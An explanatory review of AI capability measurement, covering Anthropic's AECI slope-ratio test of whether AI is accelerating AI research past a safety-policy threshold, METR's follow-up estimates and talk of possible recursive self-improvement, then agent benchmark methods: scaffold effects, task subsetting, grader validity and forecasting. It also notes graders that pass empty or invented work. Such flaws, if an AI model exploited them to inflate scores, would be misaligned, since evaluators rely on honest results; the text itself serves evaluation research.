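Anthropic has used an ability scale to help check whether AI has crossed a threshold in its safety policy: speeding up research enough to compress two years of progress into one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, introduced the scale, which is the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and is called the Anthropic ECI, or AECI.

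The data covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Each configuration of a model, such as with or without reasoning before the answer, counted as a separate model. Anthropic fitted the internal and public results together to put them on one scale. But few models and tests appeared in both datasets, and Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not comparable with public scores.

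Anthropic then took the best configuration of each of its models, dropped any model that didn't improve on its predecessors, and plotted the remaining scores against time. It chose a break point and fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the break. Anthropic repeated this with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

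The high figure depends on very little data. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two months before it announced Mythos Preview. If the later line joins only those two models, an error of one point in Mythos Preview's score changes the later growth rate by about 6 points a year, and its ratio to the earlier rate by almost 0.4.

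That score was especially uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic repeated the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range that contained 95% of the results. Random subsets overlap heavily, so this probably understates the uncertainty. For a plain average of many benchmarks, the averages of random 80% subsets vary by only

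$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.8}{0.8}} = 0.5$$

times as much as the averages of newly drawn sets of benchmarks would. Fitting an IRT model is more complicated than taking an average, but error bars roughly twice as wide would be a reasonable guess, and Anthropic already described its bars for Mythos Preview as quite large.

Anthropic also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. In a second check, it refitted the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The second check is a sensible response to the problem of overestimated difficulties. The card describes the slope ratio as relatively stable when data are removed, but its conclusion says the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. Both statements can be true if the trend bent upward in every check,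 but by different amounts.

Anthropic was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include. A different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. Anthropic kept the benchmarks it regularly tracks and acknowledged that this is also a selection. Random subsets of these benchmarks can't show the effect of that choice, because they all come from the same list.

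The method could also raise false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had tested a similar method on artificial data. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the cases where none had occurred. That share ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. The paper recommends using the method to decide what to investigate, not as proof. Anthropic did look for other evidence, and concluded that the acceleration was real but that human research had caused it, so Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold.

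### From a jump to a trend

A one-off jump can look like a lasting acceleration. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend through Opus 4.6, which rose by 13.6 points a year. If a jump of that size came midway through a year of evenly spaced releases and the pace otherwise stayed the same, a straight line fitted to that year's scores would have a slope of $13.6 + 1.5 \times 5.8 \approx 22$ points a year, or 1.6 times the old slope. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, was consistent with a one-off jump because it was only one point above the old trend, within the error bars. Anthropic left it out of the slope ratio because it was weaker than Mythos Preview.

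Later data made that explanation less plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an estimate of about 1.7 in a later system card for a Claude Haiku model, and one of about 1.9 after METR added models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could still fit one jump at Mythos Preview, but the unreleased ones rule it out. A jump combined with a smaller acceleration is also possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redraws METR's chart with different subsets of models and finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well.

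The estimate of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025, and its 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 (nearly a tripling). The choice of method therefore mattered more than the uncertainty within METR's main method.

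METR based its overall judgement that progress had roughly doubled on interviews and internal records as well as this scale, though it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may not extend to messier work.

METR's ratio would have been higher if its baseline had started earlier. On public data, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024, almost exactly when METR's baseline begins, so METR was comparing the past year with a period when progress was probably already fast.

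When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so part of its apparent acceleration was its scores catching up with its models' true ability. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so their scores exaggerate how fast the field was moving before. The first would be a weak link between old and new results, and the second would be differential item functioning between developers. Running old and new models from every developer on a fresh set of private tasks would help distinguish the two explanations, provided the old models could solve some of the tasks and the new ones couldn't solve them all.

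## What agent scores measure when tasks and scaffolds vary

Running old and new agents on fresh private tasks is expensive because an agent may take dozens of steps on each task, instead of answering in one go as a model does on an exam question. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents on nine benchmarks. A run on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost a median of \$163 and as much as \$1,600. Running one agent on all the benchmarks in the comparison cost roughly \$800.

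Agent tests are therefore short. CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, has 45 tasks, so an agent that solves half of them has a standard error of 7.5 points. Most agents on the leaderboard also attempted each task only once, though an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, asks for five attempts at each task. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Its score then depends on the rule for combining attempts:

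| Rule for crediting a task | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Share of the five attempts that succeed | 60% |
| Success on at least three attempts | 68% |
| Success on at least one attempt | 99% |
| Success on all five attempts | 8% |

A second agent that always solves the same 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest would score 60% under every rule. The first agent is better if the user can check the results and try again; otherwise, the second is better.

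### Rankings hold up better than scores

Ndzomga tested whether testers could save money by giving agents only some of the tasks, using data from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and over 70 model configurations. Ndzomga chose tasks using some agents' results, then used the other agents' results on those tasks to predict their rank and score on the full benchmark. $R^2$ measured the accuracy of the predicted scores. It is the share of the variation between agents' scores that the predictions account for.

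| Agents left out when choosing tasks | Rank correlation | $R^2$ for scores |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| One at a time, among agents with the same scaffold | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Each new agent as it joined the leaderboard | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All agents with a particular scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

These figures use the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, which a tester wouldn't know in advance. Averaged over all methods, rank correlations range from 0.85 to 0.91 and $R^2$ from 0.46 to 0.74.

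Predictions can rank agents correctly even when the predicted scores are far off. If three agents are predicted to score 40, 50 and 60 but actually score 60, 70 and 80, the order is correct, but $R^2$ is −5 because guessing the average of 70 for all three would have been much more accurate. A new scaffold that helps every model equally could cause this error. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, $R^2$ was negative for unfamiliar scaffolds while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

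The low $R^2$ for random splits is harder to explain, since a random fifth of the agents should resemble the rest. Small groups may be the cause. One benchmark had only 13 agents, so a fifth is two or three. $R^2$ compares the prediction errors with the spread of scores in the group, and two or three agents can easily have similar scores by chance, which can make $R^2$ low even when the errors are small.

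The rank correlations are also partly automatic, because an agent's full score includes its results on the chosen tasks. If testers kept half the tasks, and scores on the two halves were uncorrelated but equally varied, the correlation between the half score and the full score would still be about 0.71. Ndzomga's correlations are well above this. But the experiments only removed tasks and never replaced them, so they provide no direct evidence that rankings would hold on a new set of tasks.

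### Keeping tasks of medium difficulty

Ndzomga recommends keeping the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks with success rates near 50% give the most Fisher information about ability. This rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, and the rank correlation never fell below 0.87. Random selections of the same size gave correlations as low as 0.54. On Terminal-Bench, though, random selection did just as well on average, at 0.98. The rule helped most on benchmarks where different tasks ranked the agents differently, such as Online Mind2Web, where it averaged 0.92, compared with 0.81 for random selection.

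On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, only four of the 65 tasks fell within the 30 to 70% range, and the correlation dropped to 0.74. Testers also need results from at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark before applying the rule. The rule can also fail after a large jump in agents' capability, because new agents may score near the maximum on the tasks it kept, and it removed the harder tasks that might distinguish them. Ndzomga therefore recommends running the full benchmark again after such a jump.

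### The closest competitors

A ranking is more likely to hold when the tasks change if it includes both very weak and very strong agents. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, which solved between 2 and 396 of its 500 tasks. Internal consistency is close to 1 when agents that do better on some tasks also tend to do better on others. It was 0.994 for all the submissions, 0.940 for the top fifty, 0.722 for the top twenty and 0.475 for the top ten.

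The top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51. The two leaders each solved 396 tasks, and each solved 18 that the other failed. In a typical pair of leading agents, the stronger one also solved about 94% of the tasks the weaker one solved. We would expect this much overlap if success depended on a single ability, but it leaves few tasks on which to compare the leaders.

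To compare neighbours in the ranking, Liu and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that exactly one of the two agents solved. If the first agent alone solved $b$ tasks and the second alone solved $c$, the difference is statistically significant when, approximately,

$$|b-c| > 1.96\sqrt{b+c}.$$

Agents ranked next to each other in the top thirty typically had different results on 61 tasks, so a lead would have to be about 15 tasks to be statistically significant. The median lead was one task, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs had a significant lead. This doesn't prove that the neighbours are equally good. On a larger version of SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs had a significant lead.

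Removing uninformative tasks can save money and make the leading agents look further apart without providing better evidence about which is best. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks on which the top twenty agents disagreed, the gap between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but agents in neighbouring ranks still didn't differ significantly. McNemar's test had already ignored the tasks on which the two agents being compared agreed.

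### How much of the score comes from the scaffold

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in each of three scaffolds on the same 50 terminal tasks. With the model fixed, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. But one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens (units of text that a model reads or writes) per solved task as another. Two agents with the same score can therefore cost very different amounts to use.

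Larger differences appear on public leaderboards. Liu and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nine scaffolds, where it solved between 168 and 317 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Part of this range comes from changes to scaffolds between submissions, which their names often don't show. Three submissions paired the model with a scaffold of the same name from the software company EPAM, and they solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

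A simple way to separate a model's contribution from its scaffold's is to treat an agent's ability as the sum of a model ability and a scaffold ability. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) do this in *Agent Psychometrics* by extending the Rasch model. Because they estimate the two abilities separately, they can predict results for a model and scaffold that nobody has tried together. For new pairings, a successful attempt had a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one 93% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 92% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 85% and 84% when they used only each task's average success rate.

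Ge and colleagues conclude that the two abilities add without interacting, but their accuracy figures are weak evidence for this. On held-out SWE-bench results, adding the abilities gave 93.9% accuracy, while using only the larger or only the smaller gave 93.7%. Most of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard, so it barely changes with the rule for combining abilities. Also, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once. Ge and colleagues warn that the abilities may stop being independent as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

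Liu and colleagues found that the better scaffold can depend on the model. EPAM's scaffold beat a rival, Agentless, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o. In six of their nine comparisons, the gap between two scaffolds changed significantly when the model changed.

Some of these changes could occur even if the model's and scaffold's abilities simply add, with no interaction between them. A scaffold that adds 0.5 to an agent's ability raises a 50% chance of success to 62%, but a 90% chance only to 94%. The same scaffold can therefore help a stronger model solve fewer additional tasks. This effect may explain part of why EPAM's lead over another scaffold, SWE-agent, shrank from 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 51 with the newer Claude Sonnet 4. It can't explain a reversal, because if abilities add, two scaffolds stay in the same order with every model.

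### Dividing the variance

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tests for interaction by adding a third term to the formula. The probability that run $a$, with model $m$ and scaffold $s$, solves task $j$ is

$$p = \sigma(\mu_m + \gamma_s + \delta_a - b_j).$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the model's contribution, $\gamma_s$ is the scaffold's, and $b_j$ is the task's difficulty. The new term, $\delta_a$, which Bulut calls the pair term, is the part of the run's ability that remains after subtracting the model and scaffold contributions. Setting it to zero gives the formula of Ge and colleagues. All three contributions vary between runs, and Bulut divides the total variance in ability among them.

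| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs where models and scaffolds cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is hard to trust because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. Suppose a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, and their agent is 2 units better than average. That result could come from a very good model in an average scaffold or an average model in a very good scaffold. The fitting program divides the 2 units between them using its estimates of how much models and scaffolds vary in general, so the result adds almost no evidence about how much each contributes.

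For the second row, Bulut repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold ran only one model. That left ten models and ten scaffolds, so the estimates are imprecise, with an interval of 2% to 39% for the scaffold's share. The Terminal-Bench intervals are narrower (82% to 93% for the model's share and 4% to 14% for the scaffold's) because many more of its models appear in several scaffolds.

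These shares also depend on which models are in the data. On Terminal-Bench, where the models range from weak to very strong, the variances behind the percentages are 2.40 for models, 0.22 for scaffolds and 0.10 for pairs. Suppose a buyer considers only leading models, whose abilities have a variance of 0.16. If scaffolds and pairs vary as much as before, the model explains 33% of the variance, the scaffold 46% and the pair 21%. The scaffold could then matter more than the model to that buyer, even though it explains only 8% of the variance on the leaderboard.

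Bulut's results partly reconcile the other two analyses. Leaving out the pair term makes the fit significantly worse on both benchmarks, so model and scaffold abilities don't simply add, but the term is small enough that adding them is a good approximation. When the model and scaffold were both familiar, Bulut's predictions missed by an average of 7.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. Predicting the average of the same model's other runs did about as well, missing by 7.2 and 4.9 points, so knowing the scaffold helped little. Errors of this size matter a good deal when only 8.8 points separate first place from thirtieth.

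Bulut also checked whether changing the scaffold reverses the order of two models. It did in only two of 15 comparisons, both between models with similar scores. Liu and colleagues found that changing the model reversed the order of two scaffolds. Both findings can be true because scores differ less between scaffolds than between models, so a smaller interaction between model and scaffold is enough to reverse the order of two scaffolds.

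The cause of the interaction between model and scaffold remains uncertain. Most pairs have only one run, so the pair term combines how well the scaffold suits the model with luck and differences in version and number of attempts. When Bulut predicted repeat submissions of a known pair, the 95% intervals contained the right ability only 58% of the time, so some of the variation must come from differences that the model and scaffold names don't show. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which evaluates agents on medical tasks, separates the interaction from luck by running every model in every scaffold several times.

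### Ranking agents and ranking models

A benchmark can rank complete agents more reliably than it ranks the models inside them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports reliability on a scale from 0 to 1 for the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete agents, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. Ndzomga's stable rankings are of complete agents, so they are weaker evidence of how well the winning model would do in a different scaffold.

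Adding tasks can't remove this uncertainty. With unlimited tasks and $n$ scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pair}}/n}.$$

With Bulut's Terminal-Bench variances, testing in one scaffold would give a reliability of 2.40/2.50 = 0.96. With the variances for the buyer's leading models, one scaffold would give 0.16/0.26 = 0.62, and testing every model in two scaffolds would raise this to 0.76. Hardy and colleagues estimated that even unlimited tasks would add at most 0.10 to the reliability of any of their nine model rankings. For Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

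Across the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues couldn't tell whether scores varied more between models or between scaffolds, and their estimates are uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. Bulut found clearly more variation between models. But Bulut's data come from programming and terminal work, and scaffolds may well matter more in web browsing, where they determine how the model sees and uses a page. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) report a large scaffold effect in simulated customer service. Switching between τ-bench's four built-in scaffolds moved one model's score by up to 26.7 points and changed the models' ranking.

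The average effect of a scaffold can also hide large effects on individual tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that scaffolds made little difference to safety results on average but changed a DeepSeek model's result on one benchmark by 47.5 points.

### Graders that nobody has checked

All these analyses assume that the graders are right. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that few developers of agent benchmarks have shown this. Caban divides an evaluation into three stages, which are creating the tasks, simulating the user and judging the result, and proposes that the validity of the whole is at most the product of the three:

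$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3.$$

If the stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid information, at most 42% remains. Caban presents this as a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and it assumes that the losses at each stage are independent. The bound can't yet be calculated for any of the well-known benchmarks Caban examined, because nobody has measured the judging stage in a suitable way. Caban therefore regards the validity of their scores as unknown rather than proven to be low.

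Many agent benchmarks grade with a fixed rule. SWE-bench runs a project's tests, and τ-bench compares the final state of a database with the correct one. A fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same result, but that verdict can be wrong. Caban gives the example of a grader that looks for the word "Paris" in answers about the capital of France. It would accept an answer that says the capital is Madrid, not Paris.

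Comparing a grader's decisions with people's can reveal such errors if the comparison corrects for chance agreement. When agents fail 90% of tasks, a grader that rejects everything agrees with a perfect human grader 90% of the time, but a chance-corrected measure would give it zero. In one study that Caban cites, matching text in this way scored 0.05 against human graders, a language model scored 0.57, and two people scored 0.84 against each other.

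In Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different failures, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. The count is also somewhat unfair to benchmarks with fixed rules, because it includes SWE-bench and τ-bench even though Caban accepts that agreement between graders isn't defined when there is only one rule. These benchmarks' developers would do better to check whether the rule accepts wrong work or rejects good work.

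Such checks have found serious errors. Caban reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. An agent that scores 60% and passes all of those tasks has solved only 35% of the others. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, and rescored submissions. The leading agent fell from 48.3% to 46.3% but stayed first. Lower down, an IBM agent fell from 23.7% to 22.3% and dropped behind a rival that stayed at 23.0%. As in Ndzomga's experiments, the correction changed scores more than rankings, except between agents with close scores.

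Errors in the published results can be larger still. Bulut found that the data file for a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported score of 69.6% marked every task as a failure, and that another run's file had a similar fault. Leaving these two runs in the SWE-bench analysis would have multiplied the estimated variance of the pair term by more than five. An analyst could easily have mistaken this increase for a strong interaction between models and scaffolds.

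Zhang and colleagues describe a more extreme case in their own benchmark, where agents download trade records, remove duplicates and submit the cleaned set. The scaffold did most of this work, and the grader checked the submission's format but not whether its records were correct. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. Invented records got the same score as the correct ones.

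Zhang and colleagues then gave the model control of the work and compared its records with the correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974, while two older open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0. Neither change alone was enough to separate the models. With the old scaffold, the models submitted identical records, so even a perfect grader would have given them equal scores. The new scores also partly measure whether a model can copy out a long set of records, and the weakest models may have failed at that rather than at deciding what to do.

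## Which scores predict results on unseen tasks?

Even a correctly graded score helps a buyer only if it predicts how an agent will do on tasks it hasn't attempted. Supporters of the four views disagree about what a score means, but they can all accept prediction as a test. The plain average, a single ability and a profile can each produce forecasts, while critics of the single number expect its forecasts to fail when the work changes.

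An agent's results are harder to forecast on tasks that are less like those it has been tested on. Suppose an agent has results on a coding benchmark that includes bug fixing. The easiest result to forecast is on another bug from the same source, a new item from a known task. Results on a new task, such as translating programs into another programming language, are harder to forecast, and results on a new benchmark with its own subject, format and grading are harder still.

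### Measuring a forecast

Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the forecast and actual scores. If the forecasts for three tasks are 70%, 50% and 40% and the agent scores 60%, 55% and 55%, the differences are 10, 5 and 15 points, so the mean absolute error is 10 points.

$R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the forecasts explain, also depends on how much the systems' scores differ. With a typical forecast error of 5 points, $R^2$ is 0.94 if the standard deviation of the scores is 20 points and zero if it is 5. Adding very weak and very strong models can therefore raise $R^2$ without improving any forecast.

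For single items, which an agent either solves or fails, researchers often use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\hat p_{\text{success}} > \hat p_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac12 P(\hat p_{\text{success}} = \hat p_{\text{failure}}).$$

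Suppose two solved items had forecasts of 90% and 60%, and two failed items had 70% and 20%. There are four ways to pair a solved item with a failed one, and the solved item has the higher forecast in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving every forecast would leave it at 0.75, because only the order counts. Researchers therefore also check calibration by sorting the forecasts into bands, comparing the average forecast in each band with the actual success rate, and averaging the gaps.

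### From a capability score to a time horizon

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests whether the single scale behind Epoch AI's index predicts METR's time horizon, which was not yet among the benchmarks used to build the scale. The researchers fitted a straight line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models with a known horizon. They used the remaining models to check the line, and report an $R^2$ of 0.85.

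They did the same with single benchmarks, but only 18 of the 38 had enough models in common with METR's data. The median $R^2$ was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative $R^2$, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. Six benchmarks beat the combined scale, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but each had at most 13 models, about half as many as the scale did.

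The negative values must come from held-out models, because a least-squares line can't predict worse than the average does on the data used to fit it. The 0.85 presumably comes from held-out models too, though the researchers don't say so explicitly. If so, it rests on only about ten models. The reported $R^2$ values of 0.71 and 0.81 for benchmark scores describe only fit, because those scores helped set the scale.

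An $R^2$ of 0.85 still allows large forecast errors. If one standard deviation in the time horizon is a factor of eight, or three doublings, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.15} \times 3 \approx 1.2$ doublings. A model with a forecast of two hours could easily have a horizon of 54 minutes or four and a half hours.

The combined scale also has an advantage in this comparison that has little to do with ability, because combining many benchmarks averages out the peculiarities of each one. A plain average of the same benchmarks would do some of this too. The result is therefore a good reason to use many benchmarks instead of one, but it doesn't show that an estimated ability predicts better than an average.

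### Forecasting single questions from their demands

Zhou and colleagues tested whether ADeLe's demand ratings predict which questions a model will answer correctly. For each of their 15 models, they trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, on each question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. They compared these forests with two other predictors. One was a random forest trained on each question's embedding, a list of numbers calculated from its words. The other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. Training took four seconds per model for the demand-based forests, on a laptop processor, and about 300 hours for the fine-tuned Llama, on a graphics processor.

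All results in the table are for held-out questions. For the harder tests, Zhou and colleagues withheld whole tasks or whole benchmarks from training.

| Model predicted | Ratings, new items | Ratings, new tasks | Ratings, new benchmarks | Fine-tuned Llama, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
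| o1-mini | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 32B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Babbage-002 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Average of all 15, weighted by accuracy | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The fine-tuned Llama also averaged 0.84 on new items, and on new tasks it was slightly behind the ratings, at 0.79. The embeddings fell from about 0.80 on new items to 0.74 on new tasks and 0.48 on new benchmarks, which is worse than chance. Their predictions probably relied on words that went with success in the training benchmarks, which no longer helped when the benchmark changed.

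On new benchmarks, the ratings have an advantage mostly for models without reasoning training. The advantage is about 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for the largest Llama, but less than 0.01 for o1 and the largest distilled DeepSeek model. Leading models now usually reason before answering, so the smaller margins probably better indicate how much the ratings would help today. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline seen on new benchmarks partly to gaps in the training data, because their benchmarks often make quite different demands, and partly to a shortage of very hard questions. The shortage seems a weaker explanation for o1, whose results were much easier to predict when the questions came from familiar benchmarks.

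The ratings have a clearer advantage in calibration. On new benchmarks, their average calibration error was 3.7 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for the fine-tuned model. For o1, the errors were 1.5 and 9.5 points. The ratings were therefore much better at predicting how often o1 would succeed than at identifying which questions it would fail. Some of this accuracy may come from errors on different benchmarks cancelling out within a band.

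Zhou and colleagues note that a model's average accuracy has an AUROC of 0.5 on single items, because it gives every item the same forecast. This baseline is easy to beat, even without ratings. For Agent A, the strong coder in the earlier examples, forecasting 80% for every coding item and 40% for every office item gives an AUROC of 0.71 on an equal mix. The agent's average on each known task would be a fairer baseline for new items, but it can't be calculated for a task where the agent has no results.

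The forecasts also test the ratings more directly than they test the published profiles. The random forest is not given a model's 18 estimated abilities, so its success is only indirect evidence that someone could forecast equally well from a profile.

### Sixteen answers and 112 tasks

A profile might be most useful for a new model with few results. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested this on WILD, a dataset of 65 models' answers to all 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They estimated the items' properties from 55 models and treated the other ten as new, repeating this with 20 random splits.

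Each new model answered a few items from 16 tasks. An IRT program estimated its abilities from these answers, keeping the item properties fixed, and forecast its success rate on 112 other tasks. The chance of solving item *j* was

$$p_j = \sigma\Big(a_j\big(\theta_g + \sum_d k_{jd}\,\theta_d - z_j\big)\Big),$$

where $\theta_g$ is a general ability that counts on every item and $k_{jd}$ is the weight of each narrower ability $\theta_d$. There were three abilities in all, including the general one. After 16 answers the mean absolute error was below 7 percentage points, and after 128 it was below 6.

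When Krumdick and colleagues chose the items in advance, a statistical model with one ability did about as well as one with several abilities for up to 32 answers, provided that it also got informative items. With more answers, the version with several abilities did better. It also had the lower error on every task after 128 answers when the program chose each item based on the previous answers. Qwen2-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, was the hardest to predict, and using several abilities reduced the error considerably even after 16 answers. For Phi-4, however, the error was much smaller with one ability, even after 128 answers.

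A separate regression for each target task overtook both IRT models at 1,024 answers, but it had the advantage of being trained specifically for those tasks. Drawing the same number of items from more tasks tended to reduce errors on unseen tasks, especially in models with several abilities.

The plain average predicts results much more accurately when the new items come from a task the model has already attempted. This table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points for new items from a single known task, using the best way of choosing items for each method.

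| Method | After 2 answers | After 16 | After 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, adjusted towards other models' results | 15.2 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Regression | 10.2 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| One ability, with discrimination | 8.9 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Several abilities | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

The adjustment adds five extra answers, scored at the other models' average, to a model's own answers. If the other models average 80% and a new model solves one of two items, the forecast is (5 × 0.8 + 1)/7, or 71%. On an unseen task, a new model has no answers of its own, so every new model gets the same forecast, which is the other models' average.

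The methods may be so close to each other after 128 answers because little avoidable error remains. Krumdick and colleagues checked each forecast against 128 held-out items, so even a forecast equal to the model's true success rate would miss by about 3 points by chance. But the error of almost 7 points on unseen tasks is mostly real forecasting error. If errors follow a bell curve and are independent between models, a model forecast to lead another by 10 points on one such task would actually do worse about one time in five.

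Choosing items by how much information they give per token reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the items that used the fewest tokens worked much worse, because they gave too little information about ability.

### What these tests can establish

The tasks in WILD were new only to the ten test models. The other 55 models had already answered every item, so the program had data on how hard the unseen tasks were and used it to choose items. The results therefore apply to a new model on old benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues tested the opposite case, an old model on new benchmarks, where the program had information about the questions' demands but no results on them.

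| Study | What it predicts | What is known beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | A model's time horizon | The model's benchmark scores and other models' horizons |
| Zhou and colleagues | Success on one question | The model's results elsewhere and the question's demands |
| Krumdick and colleagues | Success rate on a task | A few of the model's answers and 55 other models' results on the task |

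An $R^2$ of 0.85, an AUROC of 0.75 and an error of 7 points can't be ranked against one another because they measure different things. For example, someone who knew the exact success rate on every task, but nothing about the individual items, would predict task averages with no error but have an AUROC of 0.5 within each task.

The ADeLe Team argue that the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon predict less well than ADeLe because each has only one dimension. Krumdick and colleagues' results support this when there is plenty of data about each model, but not when there is little. Zhou and colleagues mainly compare ADeLe with embeddings and fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether it would beat the Epoch Capabilities Index on the same tasks.

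In both WILD and the time-horizon test, researchers divided the models at random instead of by release date, so neither shows how well old data predict the next generation of models. Ndzomga's agent experiments suggest that predicting the next generation is harder, because predicted scores were less accurate for agents new to the leaderboard.

### From benchmarks to real work

None of the three studies compares scores with results in a workplace. ADeLe's questions are self-contained text, and WILD consists mostly of short tasks with clear answers. Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis, though a check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 tasks found no significant loss of accuracy when the model reasoned. METR's tasks are closer to an agent's work but are still a test suite. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its capability scores may not represent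 real-world capability, because many benchmarks are unrealistic and companies often deploy models with different prompts and scaffolds.

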